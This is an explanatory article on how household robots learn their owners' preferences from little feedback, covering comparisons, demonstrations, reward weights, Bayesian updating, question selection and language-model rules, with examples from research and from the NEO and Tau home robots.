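# How ordinary users teach household robots their preferences with very little feedback

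## What does it mean to teach a household robot a preference?

A household robot does domestic work such as vacuuming, folding laundry or putting away dishes. Self-steering vacuum cleaners have been common for years, and companies have now begun to sell and rent out robots with arms and hands, which should in time handle many chores instead of one. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that every leading company working on the harder household tasks starts from a foundation model, a large model that developers first train on broad data, such as video or recordings of robots at work, and then adapt to particular jobs. This training can give a robot a general competence with cups and towels, but it can't teach the robot how the people in a particular home like them handled. Preference learning is the part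 of robotics that studies how a robot can learn this from those people, most of whom have no technical training and little time to give.

A preference is how a person wants a task done when there are several ways to complete it. Suppose a robot has to bring a full mug of coffee to someone's desk, where a laptop stands open. Gripping the mug, keeping it level and putting it down gently are skills, and whose desk is whose is a fact about the home. A robot with those skills and that knowledge could still deliver the coffee either by passing the mug straight over the keyboard, which is quickest, or by going around the laptop, which takes longer. Which route the person wants is a preference, and personalization means changing a robot's behaviour to fit a particular person or household.

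In practice, only the owner can tell when the robot has got a preference wrong. Anyone can see a spill, and a visitor could check whose desk is whose, but a visitor couldn't know whether carrying the coffee over the keyboard was a mistake. One owner would be horrified, while another has a waterproof keyboard cover and prefers the quicker route because it keeps her coffee hot.

It also affects who should do the teaching. Once a company has taught one robot to open a drawer, it can send the result to all the others, so a long lesson is worthwhile. The robotics company Physical Intelligence collected under nine hours of data for most of a set of difficult showpiece tasks, such as turning a key in a lock. Rivière and Denain put the robot's average success on the set at around 52%. A household won't spend nine hours teaching its robot how to carry a mug.

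Some cases fall between the categories. The investment firm EQT backs 1X, which makes the humanoid home robot NEO. In *Meet NEO, the Robot Ushering In The Age of The Home Robot*, EQT predicts that each NEO will learn its owner's preferences, such as where specific items should go, while also getting better at tasks like opening a drawer. Opening a drawer is a skill, but where items go can involve both a fact and a preference. A camera could establish the fact that the mugs are now in the left-hand cupboard, but not that the owner prefers them there, since the owner may just have been too busy to move them.

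### Ways of teaching

The easiest way to teach a robot a preference is by comparison. The robot shows two ways of carrying a mug, on a screen or with its own arm, and the person picks the better one. This takes no special knowledge, but the robot learns very little from the answer. It can't tell why the person chose that way or whether they thought either was any good.

To give a demonstration, a person can steer the robot through a task with a controller or move its arm by hand, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. This gives the robot a trajectory, the full path of its movement through one attempt. The trajectory also includes movements the person never intended, such as a detour she made because her elbow hit the chair.

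Users can also correct the robot while it works or just afterwards. If it moves a mug towards a laptop, for example, the owner might push the arm away, nudge a joystick or say "further left". This takes less effort than demonstrating the whole task, but it gives information mainly about the part she changed. If she changes nothing, the robot can't easily tell whether she approved or had looked away.

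A spoken rule can cover many situations. "Never carry drinks over electronics" applies to every mug and laptop in the house, as long as the robot can connect the words to what its cameras pick up and decide whether, for example, soup counts as a drink. End-user programming tools let people without programming training set rules or build routines for a device, such as "When the dishwasher finishes, put the glasses away first, but never after ten at night." A routine like this is exact and the owner can read it back, but she has to foresee the cases it should cover.

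### From a lesson to the next mug

Whatever form the lesson takes, the robot has to turn it into something it can use next time. Many methods begin with features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour that a person may care about, such as the distance between the mug and the laptop, the mug's height above the desk, its tilt, or the length of the trip. A reward function is a formula that scores behaviour, often by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. An owner who worries about her laptop would put a large weight on distance and a small one on speed, and the robot learns her preference by estimating these weights.

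A policy is the rule or trained model that selects the robot's action in each situation. A robot that has only copied a few of its owner's movements into a policy may keep swinging left even after someone moves the laptop to the left. If it has instead learned roughly how much weight to give to distance from the laptop, it can work out a new route.

The robot also starts with a prior, which is what it assumes about preferences before this user has taught it anything. Its designers might have it treat every set of weights as equally likely, or they might build in the guess that this owner, like most people, wants drinks kept away from electronics. The prior would hardly matter after thousands of lessons, but after only three, the robot's estimate of what the user wants still depends heavily on it. The robot may therefore seem to learn faster in a household with ordinary tastes than in one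 with unusual tastes, even if both teach it equally well.

### Why feedback is scarce

People buy household robots to save time, and time spent teaching them reduces that benefit. Rivière and Denain estimate that household robots are two to ten times slower than a person, which they consider tolerable because the owner can do something else while the robot spends half an hour folding laundry. When she is teaching it, though, she has to watch. If she compares two complete half-hour attempts at the laundry, one answer takes her an hour and five answers take five hours. Researchers shorten this by using short clips and simulated movements, which are quicker to judge but leave out some of what she would notice in the room.

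Users also have limited attention. *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, by Radka, Layne and Cakmak, reports two online studies. In the longer one, participants spent an average of 49 minutes rating and comparing pictures of robots. Four of the 40 recruits failed an attention check built into the comparison questions, and the researchers excluded their data. A robot at home has no experimenter to remove careless answers, and its owner isn't paid the $10 that each participant received.

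Guiding a robot's arm through a chore takes strength and reach, which some of the people who would benefit most from a robot lack. It also means standing close to the machine. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at Berkeley, warns in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that humanoids are heavy, may thrash around as they get up from a fall, and can pinch somebody who tries to pick them up. Some lessons are risky themselves, because the most direct way for a robot to learn whether its owner minds a mug above her laptop is to carry one there. Recording a lesson also means recording the home, which many families will want to limit.

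Even a patient user has few chances to teach some preferences. A robot that empties the dishwasher every day has hundreds of chances a year to learn where the plates go, but perhaps only one to learn what to do with the Christmas gravy boat. Homes also change, and Rivière and Denain point out that a user would not want to retrain the robot after buying new pans or a different duvet.

### Home robots in late 2026

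1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch statement, promises that from the first day the robot will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" who guides the robot remotely. NEO relied heavily on this help at launch, and Fortune (2025) noted that it did nothing autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter.

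1X later claimed in a press release that NEO generates and carries out actions "across countless scenarios", and Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, mentions a software update that 1X said would reduce human involvement. Yet according to OODAloop, the company had not specified which functions would work without help at launch, and in October the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. It is also unclear how many private buyers have one. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for first deliveries, while Contrary Research's investor profile *1X* reports that initial consumer deployments are already under way.

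Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, rents out humanoid cleaners by the visit. Min (2026) reported in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, for Euronews, that it had cleaned more than 50 homes by September, with a trained operator controlling each robot remotely. By early November it had done a couple of hundred cleanings. Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl said then that the robot could vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), a summary of a magazine reporter's test. Making beds and folding laundry still required an operator, whose motions the robot copied. The reporter's first visit ended early after the robot struggled on the front stairs and stalled repeatedly. The second went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

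In August, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, had told CBS News that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum" and that mostly humans directed this. His remark may well be compatible with Weinzierl's, because pushing a vacuum cleaner is a skill, whereas choosing where to push it and what to leave alone depends on the home and the people in it. Tau has relied on its operators to make that choice, and Koch expects to phase them out around 2028 or 2029.

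Robots without an operator do best at laundry and tidying. In February Rivière and Denain judged both tasks "validated in lab", one step short of pilot deployment. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and its robots had tidied bedrooms in homes outside the training data. Folding counts as good enough if an average person would find it satisfactory, and for tidying someone may show or tell the robot beforehand where each kind of item belongs. So a robot could meet both standards without learning anything about what its own household likes.

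Owners can give NEO chore lists, schedules and spoken requests, and Jang and colleagues describe a memory that lets the robot recall earlier conversations and adapt its responses. The Robot Report adds "no go" zones, which the robot will never enter. These are simple rules and facts about the home. The launch statement describes no way for an owner to guide NEO's arm or choose between two versions of a movement. The 1X Expert does give demonstrations, but unless the owner has left instructions, a recording of the Expert folding towels shows the Expert's way of folding them.

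Tau's customers have fewer ways to give feedback. They can't talk to the robots because the company keeps the microphones off, as Min found in Tau's privacy policy. They can't push a robot's arm because Tau's technicians watch that people and robots don't get too close. Tau says that its robots adapt to individual spaces and preferences, but Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* cautions that the news report carrying this claim did not evaluate it independently.

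### How studies measure success

Because there is so little to observe in real homes, the evidence on what people can teach comes mainly from experiments. In many of these, the researchers assign the preference. For example, a participant reads that the robot should keep a mug low and well away from a laptop. She then teaches this to the robot by answering comparison questions or pushing its arm, and the researchers score how well the robot's behaviour matches the instruction.

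When researchers give every participant the same goal, they have a right answer to measure against. They can count how many lessons it took, measure how far off the robot still is, and compare two teaching methods fairly. But this design only tests whether people can convey a goal they already have in words. At home, nobody gives the owner a goal. She may never have thought about the route a robot should take with a mug until she saw a bad one, or she may favour the wide route until she has waited for her coffee a few times, and her husband may want something else.

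Other studies let participants teach their own preferences, so researchers have no known correct answer to compare the result with. They can instead ask participants how satisfied they are, let them choose blind between the personalized behaviour and a standard one, or check whether the learned reward function predicts answers the researchers set aside. Satisfaction ratings also reflect politeness and novelty, and inconsistent answers limit how accurate the predictions can be. Simulated users, which are programs that answer according to a fixed formula, avoid these problems, but they show how well a method works only if people behave like the formula.

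People's preferences also vary with the task and the wording of the question, as Radka and colleagues found using pictures of robots. In their first study, 40 people chose between a humanoid and a single-purpose machine for each of eight tasks. For help with dressing, 22 chose the humanoid, but for vacuuming only 8 did. They could also answer that neither robot was acceptable, but no more than 4 did so for any task. In the second study, 36 other people could reject each robot separately, and between 16.7% and 55.6% rejected the humanoid, depending on the task. The comparison is loose because the groups differed, but part of the gap is probably due to the question. In the first study, someone who found the humanoid unacceptable but liked the stairlift would pick the stairlift, and the data would not show that they had rejected the humanoid.

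### Who takes part

Laboratory studies of robot teaching often rely on a dozen or so young adults from around a university, some of whom have worked with robots before. Even if all twelve manage to teach the robot, the result doesn't show what share of households could. If 22% of the population would fail at the same task, a random sample of twelve would still contain no failures about one time in twenty. These participants also aren't a random sample. Students who know roughly what a robot's sensors detect will give cleaner lessons than people who have never touched a robot, and they have the grip and patience to repeat a demonstration. A small sample can still show that one method beat another when the same people tried both, which is often all that the researchers set out to learn.

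Online recruitment reaches a wider range of people. The 76 participants of Radka and colleagues were aged 18 to 74 and lived in the United States or Britain, and 61 of them had little or no experience with robots. But they judged pictures rather than teaching a robot, and although the pictures showed older adults receiving help, the participants' average age was about 40 in one study and 38 in the other. Older adults who receive such help may want something different. Radka and colleagues cite work by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on robots that feed people with motor limitations. Those users did not necessarily want the robot to be fully autonomous and preferred to keep control over parts of the process, which healthy students would have had little reason to mention.

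Early customers will also be unusual, since they are people with $20,000 to spend on a first-generation machine or San Franciscans invited to Tau's pilot. One of them, Tammie Siew, told Min that the robot's stumbling made it almost endearing, "a little bit like watching a child".

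## How does a robot turn a few lessons into a general rule?

After an owner has answered two questions about how to carry a mug, her robot will still have to carry thousands of drinks past objects that appeared in neither question. Most researchers handle this by treating each lesson as evidence about the weights in a reward function. A robot can also store the owner's movement and adjust it to each new scene, or use a language model to put her preference into words. All three approaches also require the robot to know something before she starts teaching it.

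### Weights and noisy choices

If φ stands for the features of a trajectory and w for their weights, the weighted sum that gives the reward is

R = w·φ

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, gave a simulated robot arm four features that mattered for carrying coffee, including its distance from a person. Researchers can write a list of features by hand, learn it from data or ask a language model for it. In each case, the list limits what the owner can teach. If it leaves out noise, the robot can learn that she wants quiet only through a feature that goes with noise, such as speed.

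The robot also needs a model of how people answer questions, since they sometimes pick the option they like less. In the standard model, the chance that a person picks A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The rationality parameter β measures how closely the person's choices follow their real preference. When β is zero, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, the person chooses completely at random, and as β goes to infinity they always choose the better option. In between, they make most of their mistakes when the two options are almost equally good. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the same formula by imagining a person who accepts an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

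This formula assumes that all mistakes are random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models, points out that this leaves out systematic bias. Suppose an owner always picks the slower of two clips because slow robots look safer on a screen, although she would lose patience with a slow robot in her kitchen. More answers from her will only make the robot more confident in the wrong weights. The paper proposes lowering β for answers that are probably biased, so that they count for less.

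### Learning from two answers

A robot might, for example, consider only three kinds of owner. A careful owner gives a weight of 0.8 to distance from the laptop and 0.2 to speed, a balanced owner gives 0.5 to each, and a hurried owner gives 0.2 to distance and 0.8 to speed. The robot starts with a prior probability of 1/3 for each kind.

The robot asks about two routes for the mug. Route A stays well away from the laptop but is slow, so its features are (1, 0). Route B goes quickly over the keyboard, so its features are (0, 1). For a careful owner, A has a reward of 0.8 and B has 0.2. With β = 3, she picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 0.86. A balanced owner picks A with probability 0.5, and a hurried owner picks it with probability 0.14.

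Suppose the owner picks A. By Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its belief in each kind of owner by the chance that such an owner would have picked A, and then rescales the three results so that they add up to 1. For the careful owner, 1/3 times 0.86 is about 0.29. The three products add up to 0.5, so the robot's new belief that she is careful is about 0.57. It updates in the same way after the next answer:

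| Answers so far | Careful | Balanced | Hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| A, then A | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.25 |

If the owner really is careful and her second answer was a slip, that one error makes "balanced" the most likely description of her. "Balanced" leads because the first answer counted against "hurried" and the second against "careful". Neither answer points specifically to "balanced", since a balanced owner would pick either route half the time. She would have to pick A twice more before "careful" led again, with a probability of 0.58.

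A different prior could have offset the mistake. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.6 for "careful" and 0.2 for each of the others, "careful" would still lead after the contradictory answers, at about 0.50.

Robots in experiments consider far more than three candidates, and an exact calculation soon becomes too slow. Researchers therefore usually have the robot draw a large sample of possible weights and track how well each fits the owner's answers. The owner provides only those answers, while the designers choose the features, the prior and β.

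### Demonstrations and corrections as choices

When an owner guides the robot's arm around her laptop, her demonstration can be treated as a choice from all the trajectories she could have shown, even though nobody gave her two options to compare. Jeon and colleagues model the probability of her choice as exp(βR) for the trajectory she showed, divided by the sum of exp(βR) over all the possible trajectories. If there are only two, this is the comparison formula again, and the robot can update its belief about w in the same way.

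When a user corrects the robot by pushing its arm, the robot treats the push as a choice among all the pushes she could have given, and works out which trajectory each would have led to. A simpler version assumes only that she prefers the corrected trajectory to the original. Switching the robot off is a choice to stop it there rather than let it finish. Even a neat row of shoes by the door is evidence of a preference, because somebody made the effort to line them up.

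The robot has to guess which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. Perhaps the owner steered the mug in a wide loop because she couldn't reach across the desk. If the robot assumes she could have taken the direct route, it will conclude that she rejected that route.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward functions this way on simulated feedback. They treated each demonstration as better than a random movement, which worked better than comparing it with other imperfect attempts. The results show that one model can handle many kinds of feedback, but each dataset contained 10,000 short clips, so they don't show that it can do so with the amount a household would provide.

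### Choosing the next question

A robot that can ask only a few questions should choose them well. One popular method, volume removal, looks for the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) shows how this goes wrong. If a robot knows only that the right speed for picking up plates is between 0 and 10 metres per second, the method leads it to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. An answer would cut the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The paper also proves that a question comparing two copies of the same trajectory gets the best possible score under this method. The method works in practice only because the computer's search usually settles on some other question first.

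Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = the robot's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own expected uncertainty when answering

A good question is therefore one that the person finds easy to answer but whose answer the robot can't predict. In the mug example, the choice between A and B gives the robot about 0.27 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the robot asked instead about two routes with features (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), it would again think either answer equally likely, but all three kinds of owner would be close to guessing, so the answer would give it only about 0.004 bits.

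Finding the best whole series of questions is generally too hard for a computer, so the robot chooses one question at a time. It can also decide when to stop by setting a minimum amount of information that justifies taking the person's time, and asking only while the best available question is expected to provide more than that. In the example, asking about A and B is expected to provide 0.27 bits of information at first, 0.19 after one answer of A, and 0.11 after two. If the minimum is 0.15 bits and the robot has no better question, it stops after two matching answers. If the second answer is B, another question is expected to provide 0.20 bits, so the robot asks again. A mistaken answer therefore won't necessarily end the lesson with the wrong conclusion.

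People who answered both kinds of question, in simulation and with a real Fetch robot, found the ones chosen by information gain easier. Some people answer more accurately than others, and β is the robot's estimate of a person's accuracy.

### How far to trust an answer

The mug example used β = 3, but the two answers don't determine β. With β = 10, the robot would assume that mistakes are very rare, and after one A and one B it would be 98% sure that the owner was balanced. She would then have to pick A seven more times, instead of two with β = 3, before "careful" became the most likely description. With β = 1, the same answers would leave the three descriptions almost equally likely, at 0.32, 0.35 and 0.32. The robot would avoid a confident mistake but also learn more slowly from good answers, since two picks of A would raise "careful" only to 0.53.

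Researchers have often used β = 1 or some other fixed value for everyone. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because doubling every weight has the same effect on the formula as doubling β. A fixed value also ignores differences between people and between tasks. Someone with a tremor may answer comparison questions accurately but give poor demonstrations, and almost anyone finds it easier to choose between clips than to steer an arm with seven joints.

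In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β, the rationality level, by giving people a reward function and measuring how closely their feedback followed it. In simulated grid worlds, robots with a fitted β learned much better than robots with β = 1 when the feedback was very noisy. Fitting β also helped when people's errors were systematic, so a suitable β can partly compensate for what the noise model leaves out.

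They also found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function stays among the most likely whatever β the robot uses. But if she makes one, the probability the model gives her answer under her true weights shrinks exponentially as β rises. A robot that has little data on its owner should therefore assume she will make some mistakes.

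The calibration took 20 responses, though, five for each of four known reward functions. The robot then learned the actual preference from only five, so most of an owner's feedback would go to calibration. Ghosal and colleagues chose this procedure for simplicity and suggest that a robot could instead estimate β from ordinary feedback while it learns the weights.

Which kind of lesson the robot should ask for also depends on β. Ghosal and colleagues report that demonstrations were more informative when people were accurate, but comparisons were more informative when people made many errors, even if they were equally error-prone at both. So, they say, it isn't always right to follow the popular recipe described in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), in which demonstrations give the robot its first idea of the weights and well-chosen comparisons refine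 it. A robot might also need a separate β for each feature, as Merker and colleagues propose, because people don't watch everything at once.

### Which lessons leave the least doubt

Even perfect answers can leave several sets of weights possible. With two features, every possible pair of weights is a point on a disc, and an error-free comparison cuts the disc along a line through its centre and rules out one side. After several answers, a wedge remains. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines ambiguity as the size of this region and proves that comparisons can make it smaller than demonstrations or corrections can.

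With an ideal demonstration, the owner shows the robot that one trajectory is at least as good as every other from the same starting point. The owner could convey each of those facts with a comparison, so a complete set of comparisons rules out all the weights that demonstrations rule out. Comparisons can also rank two trajectories that are both worse than the best one. Demonstrations may leave that ranking open, in which case some weights that fit all the demonstrations get it wrong, and the comparison rules them out. A similar argument applies to corrections. A corrected trajectory starts from the same place as the original, whereas a comparison can also pair trajectories with different starting points.

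The extra information may not matter until something changes. Suppose an owner demonstrates a wide route around her laptop. The robot learns that she prefers this route to going over the keyboard or squeezing past the edge of the desk, but it may not learn which of those two she dislikes more. It needs that information only when the wide route is blocked, for example by a chair.

The proof depends on strong assumptions: the reward is linear, people never make mistakes (β is infinite), they can give unlimited feedback, and the robot may ask about any pair of trajectories. Larian and colleagues also assume that at least one comparison provides information that the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply. Without this last assumption, the proof shows only that comparisons leave no more ambiguity than the alternatives.

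The order changes when there is little feedback. Larian and colleagues tried budgets from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback in a small grid world, and demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every budget. A single demonstration ruled out most of the possible weights, because it counted as better than many alternatives at once. It took about 15 comparisons to come close. The researchers picked the comparisons at random, and a robot that chose them well would probably need fewer. Their demonstrations were also flawless. One or two demonstrations are probably the best start for an owner who can guide the arm well, but Ghosal and colleagues' results favour comparisons for an owner who can't.

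A robot can't learn from any kind of feedback how much weight its owner gives to something if that weight never makes a difference during the lessons. An owner could give any number of perfect lessons at an empty desk without teaching the robot anything about laptops. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this, and in their simulations robots did much better in new layouts when the teacher chose varied layouts for the lessons. That teacher was a program that already knew the right weights, whereas a person at home would have to notice for herself that the lessons needed a laptop on the desk.

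### Adapting a recorded movement

A robot can also reuse the owner's movement without estimating any weights. A movement primitive is a formula for one basic motion, such as reaching for a cup, that the robot can stretch or shift to fit a new situation. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, trace many versions back to the dynamic movement primitive, which a robot can learn from a single demonstration:

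τu̇ = a(b(g − x) − u) + (g − x₀)f

τẋ = u

Here x is the position of a joint, u its velocity, x₀ its starting position, g its target and τ the length of the movement. The dots mean rates of change, and a and b are fixed settings. The first part of the equation acts like the spring and damper in a door closer, pulling the joint to its target without overshooting. On its own, it would give every movement the same plain shape, so the term f adds the pushes that turn that shape into the owner's movement.

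To find f, the robot uses the positions, velocities and accelerations from the demonstration to calculate the push needed at each moment. It then approximates those pushes with a row of overlapping bell-shaped curves. Their effect fades out towards the end, so the spring still brings the arm to its target. When the cup is somewhere else, the robot changes g and runs the equation again.

According to Gutierrez and colleagues, the original version was weak at handling new targets. Its equation multiplies f by the distance from start to target, so a movement that ends near where it began almost loses its shape. Later versions fix this, and some add a term that steers the arm around obstacles. Others combine several demonstrations, for example to let the user vary the style of a movement while the robot performs it.

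Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, in *Teaching the Teacher*, used this method with people who gave one demonstration per skill by moving the robot's arm. A participant who taught the robot to go to a bucket of sand could link the movement to that bucket. If the arm finished five inches above the sand, it would later finish five inches above the bucket wherever someone had put it, or above a bucket of lime. If the participant named no object, the arm went back to the same point in space. Cameras found the objects by their printed tags, which most households would not want on their belongings. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that uses a camera on its wrist to put its hand in the same position relative to the object as in the demonstration. For parts that slide or turn, the robot adjusts its path as it senses by touch how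 they move.

Movement primitives need little or no prior training. The designers provide the equation and a way to track objects, and the owner provides the shape of the movement and, in Moorman and colleagues' system, the object it goes with. Her demonstration can preserve a preference that nobody listed as a feature, such as a slow, level approach to the table. But the robot has no information about which parts of the movement she cared about, so it may carry the mug over a laptop that has moved, as any robot that only copies might. A term for avoiding obstacles might not help, because the mug can pass above the keyboard without hitting it.

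### Rules written by language models

A language model can suggest what a person cared about, because it was trained on a lot of text about how people organise their homes. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a few examples of where somebody keeps things. If yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer while black and dark purple shirts go in the closet, the model might write that light clothes belong in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. It then uses this sentence to decide that navy socks go in the closet. The sentence also gives the robot's image classifier a short list of categories to look for, so the robot doesn't have to identify every garment exactly.

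The researchers tested this on 96 written scenarios with four to ten examples each. Without examples, the language model put 45.6% of new objects in the right place. It reached 78.5% when it was given the examples but wrote no rule, and 91.2% when it also wrote a rule. Rules written by people raised this to 97.5%. Common sense alone therefore achieved about half of the final performance, though it would probably do better in an ordinary home, because the scenarios deliberately included varied tastes.

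Writing a rule can also lose information. When the model applied its own rules to the objects in the examples, it placed 91.8% correctly, contradicting about one in twelve of the user's placements. A robot could avoid this by keeping the examples and checking them before applying the rule.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, describe CLIPR, a system that uses a language model to question the user. It looks through a set of typical requests, finds a preference the user hasn't specified, such as whether drinks should be hot or cold, and asks about it. After at most ten questions in the main tests, it writes a numbered list of rules. In tests using simulated users with fixed preferences, CLIPR was more accurate than language models that received only the request. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 83.3% on ambiguous kitchen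 requests and from 30.8% to 67.1% on fetching objects. On tidying, which involves many more combinations of object and place, it rose from 28.0% to only 47.8%.

In a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30, CLIPR's rules led to the right decision in 84.0% of familiar kitchen situations. A system that kept the transcript of its conversation instead of writing rules was right in 69.5%. In unfamiliar situations, where one might expect a general rule to help most, CLIPR scored 87.3% and the transcript system 85.3%, too close to establish a difference. Almost all the participants agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately, but this may overstate the rules' accuracy, because a rule can sound right and still be slightly wrong. In one example from the study, a user asked for no caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote that she avoids caffeinated drinks after lunch, which would rule out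 coffee an hour and a half too early if she ate at noon.

CLIPR also checks revisions to its rules to guard against misleading answers. When its accuracy falls unexpectedly, it may ask the user another question and draft a revision. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since the last change. With a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers, it accepted 8 of 33 revisions. The check requires the user to tell the robot whether each decision was right, and it relies on her preferences staying the same. If she starts drinking green tea in January, the robot's decisions from December will count against the new rule.

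Other systems learn rules by watching. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), a language model reviews each day's events and writes rules about when the robot should step in. It is instructed to add a rule whenever it sees a person move something that the robot could plausibly have moved for them. If the person later does the job despite the rule, the model should usually conclude that the robot's cue was too strict, not that the help was unnecessary. These instructions strongly favour helping, so the robot could try to make tea earlier and earlier for someone who enjoys making it herself.

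A written memory can also leave out the reason for a pattern. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated homes in which a resident fell ill for ten days and then recovered, while a robot had to find objects that people had moved. Language models that kept only written notes sent the robot to the right room first in 76% to 77% of searches. Using a simple list of the rooms where it had seen each object, newest first, the robot instead chose correctly in 82.1% of searches, partly because it updated the list after every room but the notes only at night. A language model that could read the full history of sightings reached 85.2%, and adding notes to the history gave 85.6%, a difference within the noise. Rules helped much more in the TidyBot scenarios, perhaps because the examples there followed a sorting principle that could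 be stated in a sentence.

In three of the homes, the resident fell ill a second time. On the first day of that illness, robots with the full history or the simple list lost about half as much accuracy as they had the first time, while those with only notes did about as badly as before. The notes included facts such as a glass now being in the bedroom, but none of the 426 notes about objects in their new rooms included the fact that anyone was ill. Preferences can also depend on illness; for example, someone may want tea in bed only when she has a fever. When Wang and Srivastava told a language model about the illness, it correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs it later deleted the explanation from its notes.

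## What can people convey by choosing between two behaviours?

How easily people can pick the better of two clips depends on the clips. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, showed five people videos of a four-legged robot walking. In a reference video, the robot kept its body horizontal at a height of 45 cm. In two other videos, it walked at different heights and tilts, and participants picked the one closer to the reference or answered "Can't decide". Each person judged 105 pairs, taking about seven seconds per answer.

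When the two robots were about equally far from the reference, participants couldn't decide on around 60% of the pairs. When they did pick one, they were right more than 80% of the time. With larger gaps they decided more often and made fewer mistakes, and for the clearest pairs all five participants always chose correctly. An example of such a clear pair would be a robot that matches the reference next to one that is 16 cm too low and tilted by 4 degrees.

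The gap here is the difference between the two robots' distances from the reference, so a pair can be hard to judge even if the videos look very different. If the reference height is 45 cm, a robot crouching at 29 cm and one standing at 61 cm are both 16 cm off. An owner who likes her coffee carried at waist height would have the same trouble choosing between a clip of the robot carrying the mug at her ankles and one of it carrying the mug above her head.

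The test measured how well people can compare two behaviours when a reference video on the screen shows them exactly what to look for. It did not ask participants how they would like a robot to walk. An owner judging by her own taste has no reference video, so she will probably find it at least as hard to choose between similar behaviours.

### Useful questions and answerable ones

A robot that chooses questions by its own uncertainty can easily ask questions that are hard for the owner to answer. In uncertainty sampling, the robot asks about pairs for which it thinks either answer is about equally likely. These include pairs that the owner likes equally and can't choose between. The information-gain method from the mug example is designed to avoid such questions.

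But a robot that picks questions by information gain can only choose among the clips it has. If they all come from one policy that the robot adjusts a little at a time, most will look alike. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore have the robot train a new policy from scratch after each round of questions, and use the "Can't decide" answers to predict which pairs people will be able to judge. They tested this with simulated users who could only distinguish very different behaviours. Their robot learned the right posture, while one that compared clips from a single policy still hadn't after 2,000 questions. Answering that many would take a person nearly four hours at seven seconds each.

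Teaching a robot a new skill through comparisons takes many questions. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) had five volunteers answer a total of 400 questions to teach a simulated arm to open a window, and they considered that a small number. A robot that can already carry a mug and only has to learn a few weights needs far fewer questions.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used six questions per task. Its system takes several sets of weights that fit the owner's answers so far and works out the best route for each. It then asks the owner to choose between the two routes whose comparison should provide the most information. It also simulates different scene layouts and uses the one in which the answer should be most informative.

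Twenty-five people aged 20 to 39, recruited from a university campus, taught two assigned preferences: a robot arm carrying coffee should not pass over electronics, and a delivery robot should not cross asphalt roads. Participants saw the routes as arrows drawn on a picture of the scene. They also answered questions from two other systems, one that picked from random routes in random scenes and one that showed variations on the robot's current best guess in a single scene. The table gives the medians, where accuracy is the correlation between the learned and intended rewards.

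| Source of the routes | Accuracy, coffee | Accuracy, delivery | Ease of choosing (1–7) | Workload (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Random routes, random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Variations on the best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages in accuracy were all statistically significant except the one over random routes in the coffee task. With simulated users, random routes had been competitive in the delivery task because they didn't have to lead to the destination, which made them more varied and so more informative. But Tung and colleagues found that people had trouble interpreting them. The choice formula doesn't account for this difficulty, since it treats a question as hard only when the two rewards are close. A simulated user can therefore score a pointless zigzag as easily as a sensible route, while a person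 may wonder what the robot is trying to do.

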